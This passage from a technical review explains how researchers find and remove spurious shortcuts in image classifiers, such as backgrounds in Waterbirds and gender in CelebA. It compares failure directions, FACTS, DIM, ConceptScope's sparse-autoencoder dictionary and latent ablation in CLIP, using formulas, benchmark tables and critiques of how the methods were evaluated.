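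They also tried fitting the SVM to the classifier's own features. The classifier had memorised its training set, and the SVM ranked images in much the same order as the classifier's confidence did. Features from Inception, an image network trained on ImageNet, worked almost as well as CLIP's, but Inception was trained without captions, so its features can't be used to describe the failures in words.

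### Age, gender and the cross-validation score

For their main test, Jain and colleagues built a training set from CelebA in which gender was a shortcut for predicting age. It had 24,812 each of old men and young women, but 6,203 each of old women and young men. A ResNet-18 trained on these images to predict age was 90% to 92% accurate on the two common groups, but only 54% on old women and 57% on young men.

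Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images and 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors. The accuracies above imply that these two groups would already make up about 71% of a plain list of the classifier's mistakes. The SVMs improve on this because a linear boundary can't curve around one-off mistakes, so it mostly captures what many errors share.

The held-out set in this test had equal numbers of all four groups, and building such a set requires gender labels, which slice discovery tries to do without. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with a held-out set as skewed as the training set, the SVMs still picked out gender, and did so better than the classifier's confidence did.

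The hardest "old" faces matched the caption "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". The caption includes the planted gender cue, but it also includes the word "young". An old person who looks young is hard for any age classifier, even one without a gender shortcut, so the direction seems to mix the shortcut with ordinary difficulty.

An SVM fitted to random mistakes would still return a direction, so Jain and colleagues use cross-validation to check whether the direction is meaningful. They fit the SVM on half of the held-out images, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correctly classified images that the SVM labels as correct and the share of errors that it labels as errors. An SVM that labels every image as correct scores 50%.

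They then varied the ratio of common to rare groups in CelebA from 1:1 to 8:1. As the planted correlation got stronger, the cross-validation score rose and the classifier's accuracy on the rare groups fell. But a high score does not show that a shortcut caused the errors. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five subclasses each, they removed some of the images of one subclass from each broad class, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The score again rose as they removed more images, although the removal only made those subclasses rarer.

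A chest X-ray classifier for effusion (fluid around the lungs) illustrates this ambiguity. Among patients without effusion, the hardest images along the failure direction were darker and blurrier. Many were AP scans, in which the beam enters from the front. PA scans are clearer but require a patient who is well enough to stand.

| Images without effusion | Share that are AP scans |
|---|---|
| All | 38% |
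| Misclassified | 55% |
| Flagged by the SVM | 60% |

These figures imply an error rate of about 18% on AP scans and 9% on the others. Jain and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use the patient's position as a sign of illness. That is plausible, but the numbers would also fit if blurry scans are harder to read. The SVM also flagged 28% of the images when the classifier got only 13% wrong, so its output is more useful for ranking images than for listing errors.

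### FACTS: making the shortcut stronger first

Domino and failure directions both depend on the classifier's mistakes. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) argues that such methods miss groups that a large network has memorised without learning to recognise. Its method, "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice", trains a second network that relies much more heavily on the shortcut, and uses that network's outputs to sort the images.

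They assume that a shortcut is easier to learn than the real task, as colour was in the experiment with coloured digits by Nam and colleagues. An ordinary network has enough capacity to learn the shortcut and also to fit the exceptions. On the training images of one of their datasets, its accuracy on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images differed by only 0.001. The second network trains with a large *weight decay*, a penalty on the size of its weights W:

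$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{CE}(h_W(x),y)\big]+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_2$$

L_CE is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is large, the network can only represent fairly simple rules. If 95% of birds stand on grass, the rule "grass means bird" reduces the loss a lot with small weights, while recognising the remaining birds would require larger weights and help with few images. The network therefore labels birds on grass correctly and confidently mislabels most other birds. With this penalty, the accuracy gap on the same training images grew from 0.001 to 0.23.

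If λ is too small, the network still memorises the exceptions, and if it is too large, the network can't learn anything. To choose λ without knowing the shortcut, Yenamandra and colleagues pick the value for which the probability the network gives to each image's correct label varies most within classes. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for 95 birds on grass and 0.1 for five other birds, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.8² ≈ 0.03. If it gives 0.99 for all 100, the variance is zero. On their hardest dataset, the variance peaked at λ = 1, which is 10,000 times the weight decay they used for ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA.

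The second step clusters each class separately, with a mixture model similar to Domino's:

$$\ell=\sum_i\log\sum_j \pi_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;\mathcal N(b_i;m_j,V_j)^{\alpha}$$

As before, zᵢ is the CLIP embedding of image i and πⱼ is the share of cluster j. The vector bᵢ contains the amplified network's raw scores for all the classes and replaces Domino's single predicted label. Each cluster has a typical set of scores mⱼ with covariance Vⱼ, and α sets the weight given to the scores. FACTS fits 36 clusters per class and lists those with the lowest accuracy first.

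### The NICO++ benchmark

Waterbirds has two bias-conflicting slices, and the CelebA hair-colour task has one. To make a harder test, Yenamandra and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals, plants and vehicles in labelled surroundings. They grouped the subjects into six classes and paired each with one context:

- mammals with rock
- birds with grass
- plants with dim lighting
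- land vehicles with autumn
- boats and ships with water
- aircraft with outdoor scenes

Each class also appears in the other five contexts, so there are 30 bias-conflicting slices. The training set has three versions, in which about 75%, 90% or 95% of the images in each context belong to its paired class. In the 90% version, for example, the rock context has 2,552 images of mammals and 50 of each of the other classes. The test set has 50 images for every combination of class and context. This table gives the Precision@10 of each method.

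| Dataset | Failure directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++ 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++ 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++ 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

FACTS and Domino tie on the two older datasets, where there is little room for improvement. On NICO++, FACTS scores more than twice as high as Domino.

Failure directions scored 0.19 mostly because the method returns one ranked list per class, while each class has five bias-conflicting slices. Even if all ten top images are bias-conflicting, their shares across the five slices add up to 1, so the average can't exceed 0.20. Ten random images from the class would average about 0.17. A fairer comparison measures only how well a ranking puts bias-conflicting images of any kind first. The amplified network still does best on this measure, but by a smaller margin.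 On the 95% version, its average precision was 0.31, compared with 0.20 for failure directions, 0.14 for an ordinary network's confidence and 0.06 for a random order.

Yenamandra and colleagues also changed parts of FACTS one at a time on the 95% version. Using scores from an ordinary network reduced Precision@10 from 0.62 to 0.36, while removing the CLIP embeddings reduced it only to 0.58. The scores may matter so much because the benchmark pairs every context with a different class. An amplified network therefore tends to label a bird on water as a boat and a bird on rock as a mammal, so the wrong label is a strong clue to the context. A watermark that appears on only one class would not provide this clue, because its absence does not suggest any particular wrong class.

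The amplified network also differs from the classifier being diagnosed. Yenamandra and colleagues compared heat maps for bias-conflicting images that the ordinary network got right, and found that it relied on the object while the amplified network relied on the background. FACTS can therefore find a shortcut that is available in the data but that the original classifier hardly uses, so the original classifier's accuracy on each slice must be checked next.

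*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) uses heat maps during the search. It applies Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that raised a class's score, and blanks out everything else before CLIP embeds the image. The embedding then mostly describes what the network relied on. With this step, FACTS improved from 55% to 60% on the 75% version of NICO++, from 61% to 67% on the 90% version, and from 61% to 65% on the 95% version. Domino gained at most three points on any dataset.

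They also applied masking to a method by Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, which captions the misclassified images and extracts common keywords. With masking, the method's Precision@10 rose from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA. Marani and colleagues point out that masking helps only with cues that occupy a particular region. It would miss cues that affect the whole image, such as noise, a change of scanner and probably the blurriness of AP chest scans.

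### When a class fails in two ways

When one class has two unrelated failures, a single failure direction mixes them. The toy dictionary from the first section had two perpendicular directions, "bird beak" at (0.6, 0.8) and "water" at (0.8, −0.6). Suppose a classifier fails on waterbirds without water and, separately, on waterbirds with a hidden beak, and that both failures are equally common. The images it gets right score high on both directions, so the SVM's w will lie roughly halfway between them, at (0.99, 0.14), with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each. The most extreme failures along w lack both water and a visible beak, which hides that missing either one is enough to cause an error.

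A linear SVM does worse when failures lie at opposite ends of one scale. If a classifier fails equally often on very dark and very bright images, no flat boundary can put both kinds of failure on one side without including the images of medium brightness. The best SVM would catch one kind and miss the other, and could still get a respectable balanced accuracy of 75%.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, found a real case in CIFAR-100, where their ResNet-18 was 54.6% accurate on aquatic mammals overall but 34% on beavers and 37% on whales. The easy end of the failure direction represented dolphins and otters well, but the hard end did not represent beavers or whales.

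Their method, DIM, looks for several directions per class and uses more information than whether the final answer was right. During training, it records each image's loss, its raw score and whether the network classified it correctly, after every pass through the data. Two subclasses with the same final accuracy can have different histories, for instance if the network learns one early and then forgets it. DIM finds directions with *partial least squares*, which looks for a unit vector w in CLIP's space and a unit vector h in the space of training records that vary together as much as possible:

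$$\max_{w,h}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x)(h\cdot z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert=\lVert h\rVert=1$$

Here x is an image's CLIP embedding and z is its training record. DIM then subtracts the part of x that w explains and the part of z that h explains, and repeats the search on what remains. It assigns each held-out image to the direction on which the image scores highest. The groups with the lowest accuracy are the suspected error slices.

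Zhang and colleagues evaluated this on CIFAR-100, treating the five subclasses of each class as the true subgroups. They summed the cosine similarities between the discovered directions and CLIP's text embeddings of the subclass names. DIM scored 23.0, Domino 12.2 and failure directions 3.1. Having more directions can raise the total, but DIM still led when limited to two directions per class, with 9.9 against 6.1 for Domino.

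The second test measured whether each method identified the weak subclasses, defined as the two below the median in each class. DIM found 57.5% of them, failure directions 45% and Domino 35%. Picking two of the five subclasses at random would find 40%, so none of these results is very strong. Zhang and colleagues also ran DIM with principal component analysis, which doesn't use the training records to choose directions, and this version found 52.5%. Using the records clearly helps to align directions with subclasses, but it raises the share of weak subclasses found by only five points.

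Both DIM and failure directions were useful for choosing extra training images. When Zhang and colleagues added images that scored high on DIM's suspected slices, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 35.6% on the worst subclass and from 33.6% to 45.1% on the second worst. Adding images chosen with failure directions raised accuracy to 33.7% and 41.9%, respectively.

### Failure directions and dictionary latents

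Failure directions and latent directions are both vectors in an encoder's activation space that can rank images. A failure direction comes from an SVM trained to predict one classifier's errors on one class, so it must be refitted if the classifier is retrained. Latent directions come from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to minimise reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty without reference to any classifier, so the same dictionary can be used for many classifiers.

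The sparsity penalty encourages the dictionary to give "water" and "bird beak" separate latents if they often occur separately, whereas the SVM's training objective doesn't encourage it to separate two cues that both predict errors. But the dictionary doesn't show which of its thousands of latents matter for a given classifier, so a second step has to rank them. A faint or rare cue may also contribute too little to the reconstruction to get its own latent, though an SVM can still find the cue if it predicts errors and the embedding contains it.

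Dictionaries also come with reference images for every latent, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that methods such as Domino and FACTS produce slices that are regions of an embedding space, not concepts people can understand. Choi and Lim later used a dictionary to reach a Precision@10 of 73% to 74% on the NICO++ benchmark without analysing any classifier's errors.

Finding either kind of direction doesn't prove that the classifier depends on a cue, and ablation can't test this because these ResNets never receive CLIP embeddings. Jain and colleagues instead used an image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input. They took the embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a cat", rotated it slightly towards the hard or easy end of the failure direction, and generated pictures from it. For cats in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rotating towards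 the hard end produced white cats on grass. Across the ten classes, the classifier did worse on the hard pictures than on neutral ones, and better on the easy ones. This confirms that the direction captures something that makes new images harder, but the test can't separate the effects of coat and background because the generator changed both together.

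## ConceptScope: finding dataset biases with a CLIP dictionary

ConceptScope (Choi and Lim, 2025) needs only a dataset's images and their class labels, whereas Domino, failure directions and FACTS also need a trained network's outputs. It uses a sparse autoencoder to list the visual concepts in each class, separates the concepts that define the class from those that only accompany it, and flags the ones that accompany it unusually often. In ImageNet's "leatherback sea turtle" class, for example, it flags the beach, where about 75% of the training photographs were taken, compared with only 15% underwater.

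### Training and filtering the dictionary

The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger version of the one Lim and colleagues studied. It splits an image into 16 × 16 = 256 patches and represents each as a vector of 1,024 numbers, with one more vector for the whole image. Choi and Lim trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on these vectors, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A latent's activation for a whole image is its mean activation over all 257 vectors.

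ConceptScope then removed latents that seemed uninformative. It dropped those whose image-level activation never exceeded 0.5 on the training images, because weaker activations did not correspond to clear concepts. It also dropped those with an average activation above 0.1, because they responded to too many images to mean anything specific. This left 3,103 latents, about a tenth of the dictionary.

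The first filter tends to remove latents for small cues. A latent that responds in a single patch, as one for a small watermark might, would need an activation of about 128 there to reach a mean of 0.5. It passes the filter only if some ImageNet photograph shows the same cue across much of the picture.

Choi and Lim named each latent using GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images. They gave it the five photographs that activated the latent most strongly, with everything outside the active region masked, and it returned two or three words, such as "knitted fabric" or "yellow objects". Naming all the latents cost about $7. The names are only for human readers, so a bad name does not affect the later steps.

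### Target, context and bias concepts

Choi and Lim sort the concepts of each class into three types:

- A *target concept* is essential for recognising the class, such as a turtle's shell.
- A *context concept* appears with the class but is not needed to recognise it, such as a beach, a forest or open water.
- A *bias concept* is a context concept that appears with the class unusually often or strongly.

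To separate targets from context, they hide parts of the image. The active patches of a latent serve as a mask that marks where the concept appears. *Necessity* N compares the original image with a copy in which the concept is hidden, and *sufficiency* S compares it with a copy in which only the concept remains. The *alignment score* A is the mean of the two:

$$N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s(x_i)}{s(x_i^{\text{hidden}})},\qquad S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s(x_i^{\text{alone}})}{s(x_i)},\qquad A=\frac{N+S}{2}$$

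The xᵢ are n = 128 randomly chosen training images of the class, and "hidden" and "alone" mark the two altered copies of each. The function s is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and the class name, and the calculation does not use the classifier that someone might want to diagnose.

A concept counts as a target if its alignment score is at least μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment scores for that class and α is a constant. All other concepts are context. The second threshold uses *concept strength*, a latent's average activation over all images of the class. A context concept counts as a bias concept if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of the context concepts. Choi and Lim compute alignment only for the 20 strongest latents in each class, since the rest are barely active.

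The sea turtle class shows how the steps work together. The table uses invented numbers and only six concepts. For simplicity, every photograph gives the same values. CLIP's similarity to "sea turtle" is 0.28 for the original photographs.

| Concept | Similarity when hidden | Similarity when alone | N | S | A | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle shell | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
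| Turtle head | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Beach | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Underwater | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Driftwood | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The beach gets a low alignment score because hiding it hardly changes the similarity, and a beach without a turtle has a low CLIP similarity to a sea turtle. With α = 0, the first threshold is the mean alignment, 0.91, so the shell and the head are targets and the other four concepts are context. The strengths of those four have a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.23, which puts the second threshold at 0.44. Only the beach exceeds it, so the beach is the bias concept.

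The result depends on α. With α = 1, the first threshold rises to 1.03 and the turtle's head becomes context. The second threshold is then 0.56, and ConceptScope would list both the beach and the head as biases. Choi and Lim compared values of α on six datasets by how cleanly they split the alignment scores into two clusters. α = 0 did best on average, though α = 1 was slightly better on ImageNet. A clean split doesn't guarantee that the concepts above the first threshold define the class.

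An illustrative calculation in Choi and Lim's slides gives a necessity of 0.9/0.3 = 3.0 and an alignment score of 2.025. Real scores are much closer together, averaging 1.01 for target concepts and 0.87 for context concepts. Hiding the train in one ImageNet photograph of a freight car lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only the train raised it from 0.25 to 0.27. Hiding the railway tracks made almost no difference.

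CLIP might associate a class with its usual background, which could make the background look like a target. Choi and Lim tested this by cutting out 100 albatrosses and pasting them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The average similarity to "albatross" was higher on ocean (0.281) than on forest (0.252). But on the ocean pictures, the alignment score for "ocean" was only 0.83, compared with 1.05 for "seabird", so the ocean still counted as context. The score compares versions of the same image, which probably makes it less sensitive to such associations. This test covered only one class. Choi and Lim also repeated the sorting on three datasets with two other CLIP models and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect). All three models learned from image-text pairs, so they could still share some biases.

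### Do the latents respond to the right things?

ConceptScope is only useful if, for example, a "beach" latent is active on images of beaches and inactive on others. Choi and Lim checked this on six datasets with labelled attributes. For each attribute, they used labelled training images to pick the latent that detected it best and to set the activation threshold above which the attribute counts as present. They measured performance on test images with F1, which combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1.

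For comparison, ConceptScope had LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2 caption the same images, then used a language model to judge whether each caption implied the attribute.

| Dataset | Attributes | SAE latent | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | Hair, accessories and similar | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds | Four kinds of background | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
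| Stanford40 | Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| DTD | Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| RAF-DB | Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The captions scored lower than the SAE mostly because of recall, since they tend to be too general. One described a man's blond hair as "light-colored". The comparison favours the SAE, though, because its latent and threshold were chosen using labelled examples, while the captions used none. The F1 of 0.78 on Waterbirds shows that good background latents exist, but even these make a fair number of mistakes, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.77.

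Performance was worst on textures and emotions. Choi and Lim attribute this to CLIP, because an SAE can only separate concepts that its encoder already represents. For medical images, they recommend training a new SAE on those images, possibly with a different encoder.

The alignment score also depends on the masks, so a latent has to be active in the right part of the image to score well. Choi and Lim compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines of 150 categories, such as sky, people and buildings, in 2,000 images from the ADE20K dataset. They scored each mask by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect mask. SAE latents averaged 0.399, while attention maps, which show the parts of an image a captioning model weights most, averaged 0.302 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.098 for BLIP-2.

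A score of 0.399 is still far from perfect. The masks worked well for large regions such as lakes but worse for small objects, because they can't be finer than the 16 × 16 grid. Choi and Lim say they need the masks only to compare concepts within a class. That is reasonable for a beach, but an imprecise mask for a small object could also hide part of the turtle.

### The bias discovery benchmark

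Choi and Lim then ran ConceptScope on the benchmark from the FACTS paper, in which each NICO++ class has its own usual context, such as grass for birds. ConceptScope first finds the bias concepts of every training class. To find birds in unusual contexts, it ranks the test images of birds by each latent it flagged for the other classes. Precision@10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked images that show the context the latent represents. For a "rock" latent, the correct images are birds on rock, and ten random bird images would score about 17%.

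The table shows Precision@10. ViG-Bias is the version of FACTS that blanks out regions the classifier doesn't rely on. GH-ESD is the later method by Zhang and colleagues, in which a language model proposes reasons for failure and statistical tests check them against the errors.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
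| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 60.8% | 61% |
| ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60% | 66.7% | 65% |
| GH-ESD | 100% | 100% | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 74.0% |

Choi and Lim took the first three rows from Marani and colleagues, whose numbers for Domino and FACTS differ slightly from those of Yenamandra and colleagues. The better methods now score too similarly on Waterbirds and CelebA to separate them. On NICO++, ConceptScope leads ViG-Bias by 6 to 13 points and GH-ESD by 5 to 9. Its results are averages over four separately trained SAEs, which differed very little.

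However, the methods perform slightly different tasks. For FACTS, the scoring uses the true labels to match each bias-conflicting slice with its best cluster. ConceptScope relies on the fact that, in this benchmark, the context that makes a bird image unusual is always the usual context of another class, so it can find birds with an unexpected cue such as rock. The benchmark doesn't test whether ConceptScope can find birds that merely lack their usual grass, which would matter for a cue that only one class has.

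ConceptScope's score also hardly changes with the strength of the correlation, although a stronger correlation widens a classifier's accuracy gap between usual and unusual contexts. The dictionary stays the same at all three levels, so the training set affects only which latents ConceptScope selects. The calculation doesn't use a classifier, so ConceptScope would get the same 74% even if the classifier labelled every bird on rock correctly. The score therefore measures how well ConceptScope finds images with a given context, not whether those images form an error slice.

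### Four groups of test images

To connect concepts with accuracy, Choi and Lim split the test images of each class into four groups. An image counts as "high" on a concept if its activation is above the average for the training images of that class, and "low" otherwise. For sea turtles, the groups could contain pictures like these:

| Group | Target concept | Bias concept | Possible sea turtle image |
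|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | A large turtle on a beach |
| 2 | High | Low | A large turtle underwater |
| 3 | Low | High | A tiny hatchling on a wide beach |
| 4 | Low | Low | A distant turtle in murky water |

ConceptScope measured the accuracy of 34 networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from older designs such as VGG to recent transformers. Accuracy tended to fall in order from group 1 to group 4. The order was the same on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the same classes, although accuracy was lower there. Networks that did better on group 1 also tended to do better on group 4, and ConvNeXt-Large, the most accurate network on average, was the best on group 4.

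The accuracy gap between groups 1 and 2 suggests that the networks benefit from the usual context. The order of groups 2 and 3 suggests that a clearly visible object matters more than context. The test needs no new images, which is useful because nobody has built a separate test set with unusual contexts for many kinds of data, such as food photographs.

The test still compares different photographs, and an underwater turtle differs from one on a beach in more than its background. The light is dimmer and the animal may be blurred or partly hidden, which could make the picture harder to classify even for a network that doesn't use the beach. The groups are also coarse, so two images can both be "high" on the target concept even if the turtle is much clearer in one of them.

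*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, supports the general pattern but adds an important exception. Wang and colleagues took the five features that contributed most to each ImageNet class in one network, and people judged whether each was part of the class or a spurious cue. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, across 357 classes. Wang and colleagues then ranked the images in each of these classes by how strongly the spurious features were active, and compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. All 89 models they tested were less accurate overall on images without the cues.

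In some classes, however, the models did worse when the cue was present. This can happen if the cue is even more typical of another class. Many of these images also had wrong labels or showed several objects. An average over all classes, like the one Choi and Lim report, can hide such cases, so the four-group test has to be run class by class to show whether turtles without a beach are an error slice. ConceptScope's *Interactive Demo* supports this by letting users pick a class and a concept and compare accuracy on images with high and low activation.

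### A bias in the data may not be a shortcut

ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class in the real-world datasets that Choi and Lim examined. In ImageNet, mannequins often appear with necklaces, and "bridegroom" is associated with East Asian culture. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, ice skating rinks are associated with New York City. Some other examples look harmless. In Food101, the Korean dish bibimbap is associated with fried eggs, but they are a common ingredient, so a classifier that uses them is not obviously making a mistake.

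The threshold for bias concepts also leaves out a comparison between classes. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as a pair of label y and attribute a for which

$$P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y)$$

so the attribute has to change the probability of the label. ConceptScope instead compares a concept's strength with that of the other context concepts in the same class. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sea turtles and crabs, and 75% of each are on a beach. The beach would probably exceed the threshold in both classes, but the probability of a turtle is 50% with or without a beach, so a classifier gains nothing by using it. A user can catch this by checking how strong the concept is in other classes, and the demo lists the five classes in which it is strongest.

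*UNMASK* states formally that a trained model may rely on only a subset of the correlated attributes in its training data, so even a cue that predicts the label may go unused. For example, the colour-naming network of Nam and colleagues made practically no use of the digits.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence to the contrary. They found that the accuracy gaps of individual classes were highly correlated across their 89 models, and they conclude that the training data influences such biases far more than the training method does. If so, studying the data once could reveal a lot about every classifier trained on it. But their result only partly applies to ConceptScope, because they chose features because a network used them, whereas ConceptScope chooses concepts because they are common.

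To justify their approach, Choi and Lim argue that errors can't reveal a bias if the test set has no bias-conflicting images. They add that errors don't show which or how many training images contain the cue, which someone would need to know to rebalance the dataset. Zhang and colleagues, who do start from errors, accept the first point and write that the coverage of the evaluation data limits what any such method can find.

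This is a good reason to examine the training data, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the cue. If the test set has no turtles away from the beach, group 2 of the four-group test is empty too. ConceptScope would then provide a warning and describe the missing images, which someone would have to collect before measuring the classifier's accuracy on them.

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split a classifier's own activations into ten concepts per class. For each misclassified held-out image, they shift the activations slightly in the direction that would correct the prediction and record which concepts appear or disappear. If the classifier mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, and the correction mostly adds "sea background", the classifier probably relies on the sea to recognise waterbirds. A concept gets a high bias score for a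 class if corrections often add it to missed members of that class and often remove it from images wrongly assigned to the class.

On Waterbirds, the high-scoring concepts matched the background fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.15 for the other concepts. On CelebA, they matched gender only weakly, at 0.16 compared with 0.12. Suppressing the top concepts still raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets, by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. Vitry and colleagues conclude that the directions a classifier depends on do not have to match the labelled attribute, though they also suspect that their ten concepts were too crude to isolate gender. ConceptScope flags "female" as a bias of the "blond hair" class. This bias exists in the data, but it may only roughly describe the shortcut this classifier uses.

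ConceptScope's masks could provide a more direct test. ConceptScope already hides the beach in each photograph and measures how CLIP's similarity changes. Measuring the classifier's probability for "sea turtle" instead would show whether that probability depends on the beach region. Choi and Lim did not try this, and the result would need careful interpretation because a photograph with its background blanked out is unlike anything in the training set. For this reason, Wang and colleagues compared only natural photographs.

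## Removing background and gender latents from CLIP

ConceptScope shows which images contain a beach, but not whether a classifier relies on the beach. If CLIP is the classifier, ablating latents in its activations can test this. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*.

The study used a version of CLIP with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each layer's output. Some SAEs used an L1 penalty and others the top-k rule. Most were trained on ImageNet, and a few on CelebA or Waterbirds images. CLIP classified the test images without further training.

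On CelebA, Joseph and colleagues have CLIP predict gender and treat blond hair as the shortcut, the reverse of the usual task, which *SegDebias* (2025) also uses. They therefore remove hair latents, presumably to stop CLIP from labeling blond men as women.

### Selecting the latents

For each layer, Joseph and colleagues split the training images into those with the shortcut, D_A, and those without it, D_Ā. They then select every latent j whose average activation is higher on the first set by more than a threshold τ:

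$$F_\tau=\Big\{\,j:\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_A}[f_j(x)]>\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)]+\tau\Big\}$$

Suppose a latent averages 0.30 on blond people and 0.05 on everyone else. The difference is 0.25, so the latent is in the set at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.5. A low threshold removes more of the cue, but also more latents that are barely related to it.

Joseph and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1. For each one, they set the selected latents to zero and measured CLIP's accuracy on validation images. They kept two thresholds per layer. The *strict* one gives the best overall and worst-group accuracy. The *relaxed* one favours the worst group, as long as accuracy on the other groups falls by no more than 4%. They then tested both thresholds on separate images.

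This procedure uses hair-colour labels to select the latents, and labels for both hair colour and gender to choose the threshold. The experiment can therefore test whether a known cue causes errors, but it can't discover an unsuspected one. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses no image labels. It describes 4,096 internal directions of CLIP in words and removes those that a language model rates as related to "background" or "location", so someone must still suspect the background in advance.

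### Results on CelebA and Waterbirds

The table shows the layer and SAE with the highest worst-group accuracy in each condition. "Neurons" are the individual numbers in CLIP's own activations, which Joseph and colleagues selected and ablated in the same way.

| Ablation | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 22.4% |
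| Latents, strict | 93.6% (layer 7) | 81.1% | 69.0% (layer 2) | 24.6% |
| Latents, relaxed | 94.7% (layer 9) | 86.7% | 70.1% (layer 5) | 36.6% |
| Neurons, strict | 92.8% (layer 0) | 78.9% | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Neurons, relaxed | 93.5% (layer 1) | 80.6% | 68.8% | 22.4% |

(The paper's main table lists 72.0% overall accuracy for layer 2 on Waterbirds, next to the 24.6%. The two figures come from different SAEs, and the one that reached 72.0% lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.7%.)

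The CelebA percentages are consistent with a test set of 720 images, 180 of them in the worst group. CLIP misclassified 40 of those 180, and ablation corrected 6 of these errors in the strict condition and 16 in the relaxed one. The Waterbirds percentages are consistent with a worst group made up of the 642 waterbirds on land. CLIP misclassified 498 of them, and ablation corrected a net 14 in the strict condition and 91 in the relaxed one.

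In the relaxed condition on Waterbirds, the worst group gained 91 correct answers, while the other three groups together lost about 18. On CelebA, the other three groups lost about two. Removing the latents therefore changed the answers mainly where the shortcut is misleading, which is good evidence that these latents contribute to the errors. But most of the errors remained on both datasets, so either the ablation missed part of the cue or something else also causes them.

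Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results makes the method look better than it is. There were 58 combinations of layer and SAE on CelebA and 36 on Waterbirds. For the SAEs with an L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy in the relaxed condition averages 81.7% across the 12 layers on CelebA, compared with 86.7% at the best layer. On Waterbirds it averages 26.9%, compared with 36.6%. Reporting the best layer instead of the average more than doubles the apparent gain on CelebA and triples it on Waterbirds. However, layers 3 to 7 all reached between 28% and 37% on Waterbirds, so the result there does not depend on a single lucky layer.

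Joseph and colleagues suggest that widespread cues such as backgrounds are easiest to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features, and that local cues such as blond hair separate better in later layers. Two datasets are little evidence for this, especially since the best layer for Waterbirds changes from 2 to 5 between the two conditions.

As a control, they ablated randomly chosen latents, which changed worst-group accuracy by about one point at most. But only 300 to 700 of the 49,152 latents are active on a typical patch, so most of the random latents were probably already at zero, where ablating them has no effect. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses a stricter control, removing the same number of concepts chosen at random from the highly active ones.

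### Latents that match the cue by accident

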